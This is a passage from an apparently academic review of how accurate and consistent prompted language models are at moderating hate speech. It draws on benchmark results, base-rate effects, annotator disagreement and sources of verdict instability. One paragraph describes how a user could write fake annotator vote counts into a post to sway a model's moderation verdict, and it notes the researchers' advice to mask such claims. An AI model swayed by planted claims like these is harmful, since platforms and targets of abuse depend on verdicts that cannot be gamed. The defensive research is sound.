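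Huang concludes that models should pick out hard cases, draft explanations, supply background and help users take part. He argues that they should not replace expert reviewers in hard cases, or older classifiers and ordinary moderators in easy ones. His own ratings of the alternatives only partly support these conclusions.

| | Accuracy in easy cases | Speed in easy cases | Justification in hard cases | Participation in hard cases |
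|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | High | Superior | Low | Low |
| Language models | High | High | Medium | High |
| Ordinary human moderators | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Experts | Superior | Low | Superior | Medium |

Huang rates a language model as equal to or better than an ordinary moderator in every column, though these ratings are judgments from the literature, not measurements. The ratings support keeping experts for hard cases but give little reason to keep contractors who make quick decisions. Huang argues against using language models for easy posts because of their cost and delay, which small specialised models such as CoPE are meant to reduce.

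Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, focus on control and responsibility. The model developer's instructions usually take priority over a platform's prompt, so the platform lacks full control even when its rules look firm. They add that testing can improve a prompt but can't guarantee how the model will behave. They also argue that moderation decisions should be open to challenge, and that models can't take responsibility for what they produce. They conclude that models should only assist human decisions or supplement human deliberation.

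Responsibility can also become unclear inside the company. Palla and colleagues warn that with policy-as-prompt it may be uncertain who or what made a decision, and that changes to prompts are hard to track. By the time a user appeals, the company may have replaced the prompt that produced the decision.

However, that conclusion doesn't follow from the fact that models can't be responsible. A speed camera can't take responsibility either, but the authority that runs it can answer for the fine and cancel it. A platform could likewise name an executive who answers for the system, keep a record of every prompt, and send appeals to people with the power to reverse the model's decisions. That would meet much of the demand for accountability without a person making each initial decision, though platforms may not be willing to pay for it.

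Keeping a human in charge also may not achieve what its supporters want. A reviewer who approves nearly everything the model suggests adds little to the decision. Creel and Hellman note that people advised by an algorithm can produce more unequal outcomes than either the people or the algorithm alone. Platforms could check how much the model affects reviewers' decisions with the method that *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) uses in college admissions. The method randomly assigns which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees, so any resulting difference in the decisions must come from the choice of model.

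### The comparison with human moderators

Defenders of prompted moderation reply that human moderation has many of the same faults. Human moderators disagree with one another, so a user's result depends partly on who reviews the case. They typically spend 10 to 30 seconds on each item, according to Huang, and users often get little explanation. If human moderation is also arbitrary and poorly explained, finding those faults in prompted moderation isn't enough reason to keep the old system.

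Gomez and colleagues offer a partial answer. Their classifiers disagreed more on posts that divided human annotators, but they also disagreed on some posts that every annotator had labelled the same way. Automation can therefore add disagreement where people had none, which is a good reason to look separately at posts that people agree on. The classifiers were weak, however, which again limits what we can infer about current models.

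The comparison also depends on what the model replaces. If it replaces an older classifier that returns only a score, users may gain a written reason for the decision. It may do about as well as a contractor who has 20 seconds per post, or better. Replacing a volunteer who knows a small forum well is a bigger loss. Neumann and colleagues point out that volunteers learn about their community by applying its rules, and use what they learn to revise those rules. They also fear that communities will reword their rules to suit the model. For many posts the alternative is no review, which leaves the targets of abuse without protection.

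Being no worse than the old system is a low standard. Platforms could blame hurried decisions and missing explanations on the cost of human labour, but that excuse is weaker if a model can cheaply review a case again or write an explanation.

People may also disagree about what users need from a reason. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people more than access to the algorithm's inner workings. On that view, a model could justify a removal without anyone tracing its calculations, just as a human moderator can justify one without anyone inspecting their brain. But a user who wants to know whether her dialect counted against her needs to know what actually caused the decision, which a sound argument for it might not reveal.

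### The factual questions

Experiments cannot settle how much consistency is worth, because that is a question of values, but much of this dispute depends on questions that researchers can test.

- How often are the verdicts right, whose labels decide what is right, and how often do people disagree about the same posts?
- Does the same model give the same verdict when someone runs it again, rewords the prompt or changes a detail that shouldn't matter?
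- How often do equally accurate models disagree, and do they make their mistakes on the same posts? Frequent disagreement supports the charge of arbitrariness, while shared mistakes support Creel and Hellman's worry about scale.
- Does a model's stated confidence pick out the hard cases? Huang's plan to send those cases to people depends on it.
- Does the verdict follow the platform's written policy when that policy conflicts with what the model learned in training?
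- Do the model's stated reasons describe what produced the verdict?
- Can a user who objects reach someone with the time, the information and the power to change the decision?

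## How accurate the answers are, and by whose labels

Researchers first tested prompting for hate speech on models that are weak by today's standards, but some results were still good. Plaza-del-Arco, Nozza and Hovy (2023), in *Respectful or Toxic?*, tried eight datasets and did best with FLAN-T5, an open model from Google. They asked it to classify each text as "respectful" or "toxic", a pair of words that had worked better than 24 others on older models. Its macro-F1 ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, and on three of the eight datasets it beat a classifier they had fine-tuned on that dataset's labels. FLAN-T5 had an advantage, though, because its developers had already trained it to detect toxic language.

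*Watch Your Language* tested toxicity detection on 10,000 comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan, half of them toxic. GPT-3.5 reached an accuracy of 0.73 and an F1 of 0.75, compared with Perspective API's best scores of 0.66 and 0.64. GPT-4 only matched GPT-3.5, so the researchers suspected that bigger models might not do much better at this task. Toxicity is broader than hate speech, since the prompt defined it as any rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to make someone leave a discussion.

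### Newer models on the standard datasets

Paschalides and colleagues published HateDecide, a much more recent comparison, in October 2026. It covers 12,975 test texts from four of the English datasets described earlier. Every prompted model judged the same texts with the dataset's definition of hate speech in the prompt, though including the definition didn't reliably help. The general-purpose models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, both with reasoning switched off. The researchers compared them with CoPE, with six set-ups of structured decision models such as Jev, and with classifiers trained on the datasets. The scores below are macro-F1.

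| | HateCheck | Dynamically Generated Hate | HateXplain | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.858 | 0.677 | 0.691 |
| Jev | 0.960 | 0.826 | 0.738 | 0.691 |
| CoPE | 0.936 | 0.826 | 0.641 | 0.676 |
| Decider | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.677 | 0.801 |

The best models score nearly perfectly on HateCheck, which consists of short constructed cases, but do much worse on real posts and comments. On Measuring Hate Speech, a program that called every comment harmless would score 0.431, and GPT-6 Sol scores only about halfway between that and a perfect score. Decider, a decision model with only 2 billion parameters, scores almost 12 points higher than GPT-6 Sol on that dataset but 31 points lower on Dynamically Generated Hate. Someone who compares models on a single dataset could easily pick the wrong one.

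Models can also make different kinds of mistakes. On HateXplain, Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Sol caught 78%, and 64% of its flags were correct. A platform that removes posts automatically would probably prefer Sol, while one that sends every flagged post to a human reviewer might prefer Luna.

Much of the difficulty is in telling hateful posts from merely offensive ones. Paschalides and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 HateXplain posts to sort into hate speech, offensive and normal. GPT-6 Sol had the best macro-F1 of the models without special training, at 0.604, but it called 42% of the offensive posts hateful. A simple classifier that counts words and short strings of letters scored 0.639 after training on 5,000 labelled posts.

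That result is less bad for Sol than it looks, because Sol had only the borrowed definition to work from, while the simple classifier could learn from thousands of examples how HateXplain's annotators separated offensive posts from hateful ones. But many platforms treat the two differently, and a model that confuses them will remove many posts that the rules allow.

The decision models identified which group a text was about with macro-F1 above 0.92 on HateCheck, but none scored above 0.54 at classifying the kind of attack, such as a threat, an insult or a dehumanising comparison. Meta's rules protect migrants and refugees only against the most severe attacks, so a model enforcing those rules has to identify the kind of attack as well as the group.

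### What trained classifiers lose on new data

A platform with plenty of labels might have little reason to use a prompted model. DistilBERT, the small trained classifier in HateDecide, scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on new texts from the dataset it had trained on. That matches Decider on Measuring Hate Speech and beats every prompted model on HateXplain.

The advantage mostly disappeared on other datasets. After training on Measuring Hate Speech, DistilBERT scored 0.429 on Dynamically Generated Hate and 0.273 on HateCheck. After training on HateXplain, it scored 0.461 and 0.334 on the same two datasets. The largest drop was 54 points. Only the classifier trained on Dynamically Generated Hate did well on HateCheck, scoring 0.845. Both of those datasets consist of texts written to expose classifiers' weaknesses.

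The datasets differ in their definitions, sources and annotators, so it is unclear how much of the loss comes from the change of definition. Whatever the cause, a classifier trained on someone else's labels is a poor substitute for one trained on the platform's own, and a platform without its own labels will usually do better with a good prompted model.

Prompted models cost more and take longer, but the differences between them are large. Paschalides and colleagues timed single decisions on HateCheck.

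| | Macro-F1 | Median time per text | Cost per million texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.976 | 1.4 seconds | $1,177 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.974 | 0.8 seconds | $120 |
| Jev | 0.960 | 0.3 seconds | $33 |

On these easy texts, Sol is only slightly more accurate than Luna but costs nearly ten times as much. The higher price is easier to justify on HateXplain, where Sol leads by 10 points.

### Random posts from Bluesky

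All four HateDecide datasets are collections that researchers put together to contain plenty of hate. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, took a different approach in September 2026. Their benchmark, ModerationBench, has 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky, with images as well as text. It consists of four sets of 1,000:

- posts drawn at random;
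- posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled as harmful;
- posts that closely resembled those but had no label;
- posts from verified organisations, which the researchers expected to be safe.

Two researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. They then gave the models Bluesky's full policy and compared the models with Bluesky's own system, which combines automated labels with human review. The results for the random posts matter most because those posts are closest to what a platform has to check.

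| Random posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Gemini's F1 is nearly three times that of Bluesky's system. Bluesky's system wrongly flagged no posts in this sample but missed almost all the posts it should have flagged, which may partly reflect a choice to act only in clear cases. The guard model Llama Guard 4 did much worse than its baseline, the general-purpose model Llama 4 Scout. Llama Guard 4 used its own list of harms instead of Bluesky's policy, and it flagged 15% of the posts from verified organisations. The top general-purpose models flagged none of those posts when they had the full policy.

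These figures are uncertain because only about 27 of the 1,000 random posts broke the rules. Gemini's recall of 0.67 means it caught roughly 18 of them, and its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.81.

ModerationBench also covers nudity, gore, self-harm and rudeness, and there is no separate score for "intolerance", its closest label to hate speech. The models may well do worse on hate speech than on the average harm, because most of the annotators' disagreements involved rudeness, intolerance or threats.

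On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the leading models all had an F1 of 0.92, but flagging every post would give 0.91, because the annotators agreed with Bluesky on 84% of them. The lookalike posts are a better test. The annotators judged 35% of them harmful, and Gemini found 87% of those with a precision of 0.80. Bluesky's system scored zero because the researchers had picked posts it hadn't labelled.

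Longer policies, images and reasoning also raised the price. Running Gemini on all 4,000 posts cost about $41, or roughly $10,000 per million posts, almost nine times what GPT-6 Sol cost on HateCheck.

### When most posts are harmless

Suppose a platform runs Gemini 3.5 Flash on a million posts, and the model does as well as it did on the random Bluesky posts. About 27,000 of the posts break the rules. The model catches about 18,000 of these and misses 9,000. It also flags about 15,000 posts that are fine. If the platform removed everything the model flagged, almost half of the removals would be mistakes.

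Yet those 15,000 mistakes are only 1.5% of the harmless posts. In the table below, the model's recall stays at 67% and its false alarm rate at 1.5%, and only the share of posts that break the rules changes.

| Share of posts that break the rules | Correct flags per million posts | Wrong flags per million posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69%, as in HateCheck | 462,000 | 4,700 | 99% |
| 24%, as in Measuring Hate Speech | 161,000 | 11,600 | 93% |
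| 2.7%, as in the random Bluesky posts | 18,000 | 15,000 | 55% |
| 0.29%, an estimate for hate speech on Twitter | 1,900 | 15,200 | 11% |

So a model can score very well on a benchmark and still be wrong about most of the posts it flags on a real feed. The table slightly exaggerates this contrast because benchmark builders often choose harmless texts that resemble hate speech, and models wrongly flag those more often than ordinary posts.

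*Watch Your Language* (2023) gave GPT-3.5 the rules of Reddit communities and asked which comments it would remove. Precision was 83% on a test in which human moderators had removed half of the comments. Precision fell to 6.2% on live comments, of which moderators removed about 2%. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% because most live comments were harmless.

The 6.2% is probably too harsh, because moderators never see many of the comments that break their rules. When earlier researchers showed Reddit moderators unremoved comments that another tool had flagged, the moderators said they would have removed 95% of them.

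The Twitter estimate in the table comes from the largest test on real traffic. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, started with all 375 million public tweets posted over 24 hours in September 2022. Trained native speakers labeled a sample of 540,000 in eight languages using Twitter's own policy, with three people labeling each tweet. On average across the languages, 0.29% were hateful.

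GPT-5.1, prompted without examples, caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but with very low precision. The trained classifiers had the same problem at every threshold. Many of the tweets they wrongly flagged were profane or aggressive but attacked no protected group. GPT-6 Sol made the same mistake on HateXplain.

The trained classifiers were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were in the highest-scoring 3.2%, so reviewers who started at the top would find hate far more often than by reading at random. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that AI should select tweets for people to review and leave the decisions to them. They estimate that this could cut users' exposure to hateful English tweets by 80%, at a cost of about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. GPT-5.1 gave only yes-or-no answers, so this test doesn't show whether a prompted model would rank tweets better.

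The volume of posts is another reason to rank them first. Running GPT-6 Sol once over that day's tweets would cost about $440,000 at the HateDecide price, and running Gemini would cost about $3.8 million at its ModerationBench price.

Platforms were also doing poorly without language models. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had removed hateful tweets only slightly more often than other tweets. A model with many false alarms could still protect more people than Twitter did, if someone checks what it flags.

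### What the labels are worth

All these scores measure agreement with labels that people wrote, and people disagree about hate speech. In ModerationBench, the two annotators at first disagreed on 31 of the random posts, more than the 27 that were finally labeled as violations. Their published kappa of 0.81 covers all 4,000 posts, about 30% of which were violations. With 31 disagreements, the kappa for the random posts alone would be about 0.6 at best.

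The annotators' disagreements give a rough human score to compare with Gemini's. In each disagreement, one annotator's first answer differed from the final label, so on average each annotator was "wrong" on 15 or 16 of the 1,000 posts, compared with about 24 for Gemini. The comparison favours the annotators, because any mistake they both made counts as correct. Gemini is therefore closer to human performance than an F1 of 0.60 suggests, and a perfect score on these posts wouldn't mean much.

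Moderators of real communities disagree too. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied five years of public moderation records from 24 Reddit communities and found that about one in seven moderation actions belonged to a disputed case. Most disputes began with a bot. In one, a bot removed a friendly comment because it contained the word "europoor", and a moderator restored it. In other cases, human moderators disagreed with one another.

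The researchers gave six language models each community's rules and a comment, and treated the moderators' last decision as correct. Llama 70B did best, ahead of GPT-5 Mini and Gemini Flash.

| Kind of case | Llama 70B's macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Human moderators only, no dispute | 0.61 |
| Dispute involving a bot | 0.59 |
| Dispute among human moderators | 0.51 |

Half of the comments in each community's sample had ended in removal, so guessing would score about 0.50. When the human moderators disagreed, the best model did hardly better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since the "right" answer in those cases depended on which moderator acted last.

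The low score on undisputed cases is harder to excuse, but the models were at a disadvantage there too. Almost 40% of the comments were in the records because moderators had put a whole thread under review, which a model can't detect from a single comment. Most of the communities were also political or controversial, and the cases covered all kinds of rules. The results support the conclusion that disputed posts are harder to judge, but they are weaker evidence of how accurate models are on hate speech.

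Some datasets leave out posts that people disagree about. For HateDecide, Paschalides and colleagues dropped posts from HateXplain that had no majority label and comments from Measuring Hate Speech that had no clear yes or no. This makes the scores easier to interpret but removes many of the cases that would be hardest for a platform. Models would probably score lower on a feed that includes those cases than on HateDecide.

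Small choices of this kind can affect a score as much as the model does. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues used 50,000 texts from Measuring Hate Speech in 2023, and FLAN-T5 scored 0.79. Paschalides and colleagues kept about 32,500 texts after their exclusions in 2026, and GPT-6 Sol, a far stronger model, scored 0.68. The two scores aren't comparable because the sets of texts differ.

Sometimes the labels come partly from language models. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (Bonagiri, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini could beat Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool at spotting harmful YouTube videos. The labels were the majority view of crowdworkers, experts and language models. If language models make the same mistakes as each other, a test like this will count some of those mistakes as correct answers.

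Human labels can also be plainly wrong. For *Watch Your Language*, two people reread GPT-3.5's apparent mistakes on comments from Reddit's r/worldnews. They agreed with the model on 48% of the comments it had supposedly flagged by mistake, including one that called another user an idiot, but on only 16% of the comments it had supposedly missed.

Other errors came from missing context. The researchers took 4,131 replies that GPT-3.5 had misjudged and asked it about them again, this time including the comment each one was replying to. That fixed 35% of the errors. They didn't repeat the test on replies it had judged correctly, so the extra context might have made it misjudge some of those.

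The older models are weak at detecting implied hate, whichever labels are used. GPT-4 labelled "There is hunger and illiteracy in the land. Only in Nigeria." non-toxic, and it tended to do the same with posts it classed as jokes or opinions. There is less evidence on newer models. HateDecide doesn't use Latent Hatred or ToxiGen, the two datasets that concentrate on implied hate, though it does use Dynamically Generated Hate, which includes some subtle hostility. GPT-6 Sol's score of 0.897 on that dataset is encouraging, but it doesn't separate out the subtle cases.

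Newer models may also have seen the test questions, because the four HateDecide datasets have been public for years and their texts and labels could easily be in the training data. Paschalides and colleagues admit they can't rule this out. It might explain part of the near-perfect scores on HateCheck, but the same models do badly on Measuring Hate Speech, which is just as public. ModerationBench is less exposed to this problem because the researchers wrote new labels for posts from 2025.

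### Languages other than English

Early results outside English were poor. FLAN-T5, prompted in English, had a macro-F1 of 0.63 on Spanish tweets about immigrants and women, against 0.75 for a fine-tuned classifier. In Italian the gap was wider, at 0.57 against 0.80. FLAN-T5 is too old for these results to be a good guide to current models, and HateDecide doesn't provide newer ones because all its texts are in English.

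The best recent evidence comes from Tonneau and colleagues, who found that detection was particularly poor in the non-European languages they studied. More surprisingly, it was worse in English than in several other European languages, so more training data doesn't guarantee better results.

These differences affect how many moderators each language needs. In the study's simulation, about 1,000 moderators helped by a classifier could prevent most exposure to hateful German tweets. Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the classifiers were worse.

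### A test that would settle the matter

A good test would start with random posts from a live feed, all newer than the models' training data. Several trained moderators would see each post with the conversation around it and label it under one written policy, and the researchers would keep the disagreements in the data. The models would get the same policy and context. They would return a score as well as a yes or no, so that the researchers could also test how well the models rank posts.

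The test should also include ordinary human moderators, working at their normal speed on the same posts. Their results would show how a model with a precision of 0.55 compares with the people it might replace. Without them, a low score could mean that the model is bad or that the task is hard.

The main obstacle is the sample size needed. When 0.29% of posts are hateful, researchers would need about 345,000 random posts to find 1,000 hateful ones. Even the Twitter study had a random sample of only 30,000 tweets per language, with fewer than 90 hateful tweets in each on average. Researchers could save a lot of work by labelling every post that at least one model flags and only a random sample of the rest, then weighting the results to match the full feed.

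The Twitter study is the closest anyone has come, but it tested only one prompted model, and newer ones are now available. Outside researchers would struggle to repeat it because they have lost much of the access to platform data that made it possible in 2022. Large platforms have the posts, the written policies and the moderators, so they could run the test and publish the results.

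## Why the same model gives different answers to the same post

Even a very good accuracy test wouldn't show whether a model will give a post the same verdict tomorrow, or after an engineer makes small edits to the prompt. Suppose a moderator tries two prompts on 1,000 posts, and each produces 850 correct verdicts. The verdicts could be identical if both prompts lead to mistakes on the same posts, or differ on 300 posts if the mistakes never overlap. If the mistakes are unrelated, the verdicts differ on roughly 255 posts.

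The flip rate is the share of posts whose verdict changes after a change that shouldn't affect it. Few researchers have measured it for hate speech on current models, so some of the best figures come from models that grade answers or judge arguments. Those tasks also involve reading a text and choosing a verdict, but the rates for hate speech could be higher or lower.

### Random sampling

When the software draws each answer at random and "Yes" has probability $p$, two runs give different answers with probability $2p(1-p)$. This is 47% for the Norlander post, where $p$ was 0.625, and 2% for a post with $p$ at 0.99. Sampling therefore changes the answer much more often for borderline posts than for clear ones.

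In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini repeatedly chose between answers to 29 questions at temperature 1. Both had an average flip rate of about 14%, but their medians were 4% and 6%. Many questions never produced a flip, while each model had eight with a flip rate above 20%.

Newer models aren't necessarily more consistent. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged the same replies in online arguments for persuasiveness three times. GPT-5.5 gave the same answer in all three runs 89.8% of the time, compared with 58.5% for MiniMax-M2.5. The much older GPT-4o-mini was slightly more consistent than GPT-5.5. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) had Luna check answers against grading criteria twice, and 11 of its 82 verdicts changed. With so few verdicts, the true rate could be between about 8% and 22%.

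Setting the temperature to 0 removes this source of variation, but operators can't always do this. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of systems that screen chatbot messages, ran OpenAI's GPT-5 models at their default temperature because those models don't accept a temperature of 0.

### Rounding at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, the token probabilities can change slightly between runs. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits would add 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because it rounds away each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101.

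The order can change because servers process many users' requests together. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a different batch size can change how the software splits up and adds the same numbers. Each calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control which batch their request joins. Horace He made this argument in September 2025 on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. Willison (2025) quotes his conclusion that varying server load is the main reason nearly all hosted models give inconsistent results. The same post could therefore, in principle, get a different verdict when server load changes.

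These rounding differences are tiny, so they mostly matter when "Yes" and "No" are almost tied. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible effects on token probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant effects on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The decision model Jev shows a similar pattern, though rounding may not be the cause. When it made the same set of grading decisions five times, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of those had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

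Models that reason before they answer are more susceptible to rounding differences than models that give a one-word verdict, because a page of reasoning has hundreds of tokens that can change instead of one. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning.

The same model can also give different answers on different hosting services. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) sent identical prompts to gpt-oss-120b through two services, always taking the most probable token. The task was to judge whether evidence supported a claim, and the verdicts differed in 62 of 279 cases (22%). Of the changes between a definite verdict and "conflicting", 28 went one way and 5 the other, so the differences were not just random noise. A platform that moves to a cheaper host could therefore get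 different moderation decisions even if it keeps the same model and prompt.

Waibl and colleagues found less variation in moderation. Across five runs, the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points. But they had deliberately excluded borderline cases, and accuracy stays the same when one verdict changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right. One model, gpt-oss-20b, failed to return a usable verdict on 260 to 299 of the 1,400 messages, depending on the run, even at temperature 0.

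### Other posts in the same prompt

A platform can save money by putting 25 posts in one prompt and asking for 25 verdicts, because it then pays for the instructions only once. When the model judges a later post, its context also includes the other posts and its own earlier verdicts, which isn't the case when a server processes separate prompts together.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, tested whether a model's decision about an item depends on the other items in its group. They assigned 2,000 social media comments, which models judged for harm, and 2,000 short answers by students to different random groups of 25. Regrouping the same items changed 11% to 22% of the decisions made by five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. This was at least 6.5 percentage points more than rewording the instruction or renaming the labels that identify each item changed. Four larger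 models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions after regrouping.

The usual accuracy measures barely registered any of this. One of them, AUROC, is the chance that a model scores a random harmful comment above a random harmless one. Judging comments in groups instead of one at a time changed it by no more than 0.033. Xie and Alanwar explain the contrast with a simple model. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, half of them lie above the threshold, and a share $D$ of their variance comes from the other posts and the order they appear in. Regrouping the posts then flips this share of decisions:

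$$F = \frac{\arccos(1-D)}{\pi} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}$$

If 1% of the variance comes from the grouping, 4.5% of decisions flip. At 10%, 14.4% flip. When this share is small, the flip rate is roughly proportional to its square root, so cutting the share to a quarter only halves the flips. The overall rate would be lower on a real feed, where few posts come near the threshold. It was also lower on a much easier task. When the same models judged whether product reviews were favourable, regrouping changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions.

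Most of the variation came from a comment's position in its group and the order of the other comments, not from which comments were in the group. The verdict on the first comment was the most stable, because the model hadn't yet written any others. Xie and Alanwar recommend judging ambiguous comments one at a time and storing the processed instructions for reuse, which recovers most of the saving from grouping.

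### Wording, layout and order

Palla and colleagues tested how changes to a policy prompt affected GPT-4o-mini's classification of requests that users had typed into a music service to create playlists. The model had to assign each request to a category such as hate, self-harm or no violation. The researchers kept the policy's meaning almost the same but changed the punctuation, shortened the text, made it wordier, or broke it into sections with bullet points. The model was most accurate with the structured version and least accurate with the wordier one. Results also varied with the policy's format, such as plain text, XML or JSON.

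The prompt with altered punctuation and the concise prompt had average accuracies of 0.7890 and 0.7897, a difference of at most two texts in a dataset of 2,115. Yet they gave different answers on some of the same texts and did better on different categories. Two prompts with accuracies this close could disagree on anywhere from almost none to 42% of the texts, so a team that compared only the averages would not know how many users the choice of prompt affected.

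Larger changes to a prompt can have large effects. Paschalides and colleagues found that adding a definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of a model's predictions, though a definition is meant to change some of them.

Majumdar and colleagues got more reassuring results from newer models. They gave Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 increasingly detailed versions of Bluesky's policy, and the models kept the same verdict throughout on 95% and 96% of the random posts. This is good evidence that current models keep most of their answers when the prompt changes. But each model still changed its verdict at some point on 40 to 50 of the 1,000 posts. Because violations are rare, that is more than the number of posts that broke the rules, which was only about 27.

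The order of the permitted answers can also affect which one a model gives. A prompt can ask for "Yes or No" or for "No or Yes", and earlier studies that Xie and Alanwar review found that models used as judges favour options in certain positions. Ganesh and colleagues also varied option order, among other details, in their factual questions. Researchers have measured this effect mainly on exam questions and comparisons of chatbot answers, so its size for hate speech on current models is uncertain.

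The choice and order of labelled examples in a prompt can also change a model's answer. Xie and Alanwar cite research from 2021 in which examples biased a model's answers towards the most common label among them and towards the labels that came last. Swapping the order of one "Yes" example and one "No" example could therefore change the answer for a borderline post. Five examples can be ordered in 120 ways, and someone writing a moderation policy has no reason to prefer any one of them.

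Systems that look up examples automatically are even less predictable. A set-up like Mazzoni and Failla's searches an archive of rulings, so when moderators add new ones, the prompt for the same post may include different examples a week later. Some of that change is desirable, since the new rulings may be better, but it makes an old decision harder to reproduce.

### Personas and places

Many prompts start by giving the model a role. Palla and colleagues used "You are a helpful content moderation assistant." Two studies of older models suggest that such lines can change verdicts substantially.

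*Hate Personified* (Masud, Singh et al., 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and FLAN-T5 on English posts that annotators in the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, South Africa and Singapore had all labelled. Telling FLAN-T5 which country a post came from improved its agreement with that country's annotators for all five countries. Given the same information, GPT-3.5 agreed more with annotators in the three Western countries than with those in South Africa and Singapore.

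A model may be right to change its answer when the location changes, since "cheesehead" means different things in Wisconsin and the Netherlands. A change that depends on who the model is told to be is harder to justify. When Masud and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to suppose it was an irreligious person, it labelled 43% of posts hateful, compared with 64% when it was told to suppose it was a Black or Middle Eastern person. The verdict must therefore have differed on at least 21% of posts, and on more if some posts were labelled hateful only under the irreligious persona.

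The models' answers also followed claims about other people's opinions. When the prompt included a claim that someone had annotated a post as non-hateful, FLAN-T5 labelled no more than 3% of posts hateful, regardless of who the annotator was said to be. Invented figures for the share of annotators who had called a post hateful shifted both models' answers too. A user could exploit this by writing a fake vote count into a post, so Masud and colleagues advise platforms to mask such claims.

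In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) gave four small open models the 16 personalities of the Myers–Briggs test, a popular questionnaire that sorts people into types such as ENFP. They report "inconsistency" rates that often exceed 70% on one dataset of tweets. These rates measure disagreement with the dataset's labels, so a model could disagree with 70% of the labels and still give exactly the same answers every time.

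The paper also measured how often a model's answer to the same tweet changed with the persona it was given. Qwen2.5-7B answered 8% of tweets differently under the two most similar personas highlighted in the study, and 63% under the two most different. All the models ran at temperature 0, so random sampling can't explain the differences.

The 63% figure comes from ENFP and ESFP, which differ by a single letter. The model's scores favoured "Yes" for every tweet under the ESFP persona and leaned slightly towards "No" under the ENFP persona. The ESFP persona had made the model useless as a classifier, so the result does not show reasonable disagreement about hard cases.

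People's answers also varied by personality type. Among 293 volunteers who labelled the same 20 texts, the average share called hateful ranged from under 50% for some types to 67.5% for ESFPs. Platforms are unlikely to moderate with a Myers–Briggs prompt, and these models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters. But a platform that adds a persona to make its model "fair" or "sensitive" should test the persona as carefully as the policy.

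### Unannounced updates

A platform that rents a model also depends on what the model's owner does with it. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) tracked how OpenAI and DeepSeek systems handled text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages in summer 2025. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat the text and counted the refusals. They also sent it to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that checks text for harmful content.

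The chatbot results therefore show how models moderate their own output, not how they would judge a user's post under a platform's rules. The endpoint is closer to ordinary moderation, and its behaviour stayed constant between announced updates.

For 5.6% of the pages, GPT-4.1 refused on one date and repeated the page on another, compared with 2.0% for GPT-5 and at most 0.2% for DeepSeek. Refusal rates on some topics changed sharply. For example, GPT-4.1's rate on a group of Israel-related pages rose from 20% to 60% in two weeks, without an announcement from OpenAI. Each topic had only about ten pages, though, so that rise means roughly four more refusals.

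Sampling could also make a model's response change between two dates, so Dai and colleagues repeated some requests 100 times. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, even though it had repeated that page in the regular checks. A single check would have missed this variation, so anyone monitoring a model for updates has to repeat the borderline cases before concluding that the company changed the model.

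Choosing a named version of a model only partly keeps its answers stable, because the provider can still change the software and hardware that run it. Waibl and colleagues compared their results with a run from about six months earlier. Most systems' results had changed by less than two points, but the share of harmful messages that GPT-5.2 caught had fallen by 4.3 points, and they couldn't find out why. The earlier run used somewhat different settings, which may explain part of the drop.

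### Fixed versions, votes and deterministic servers

The easiest remedy is to make fewer changes and keep fuller records. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) advises researchers to report the model version, the configuration and the date, and warns that neither temperature 0 nor a fixed random seed guarantees the same output. Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. With such a log, a platform could at least find the prompt that led to the removal of a user's post.

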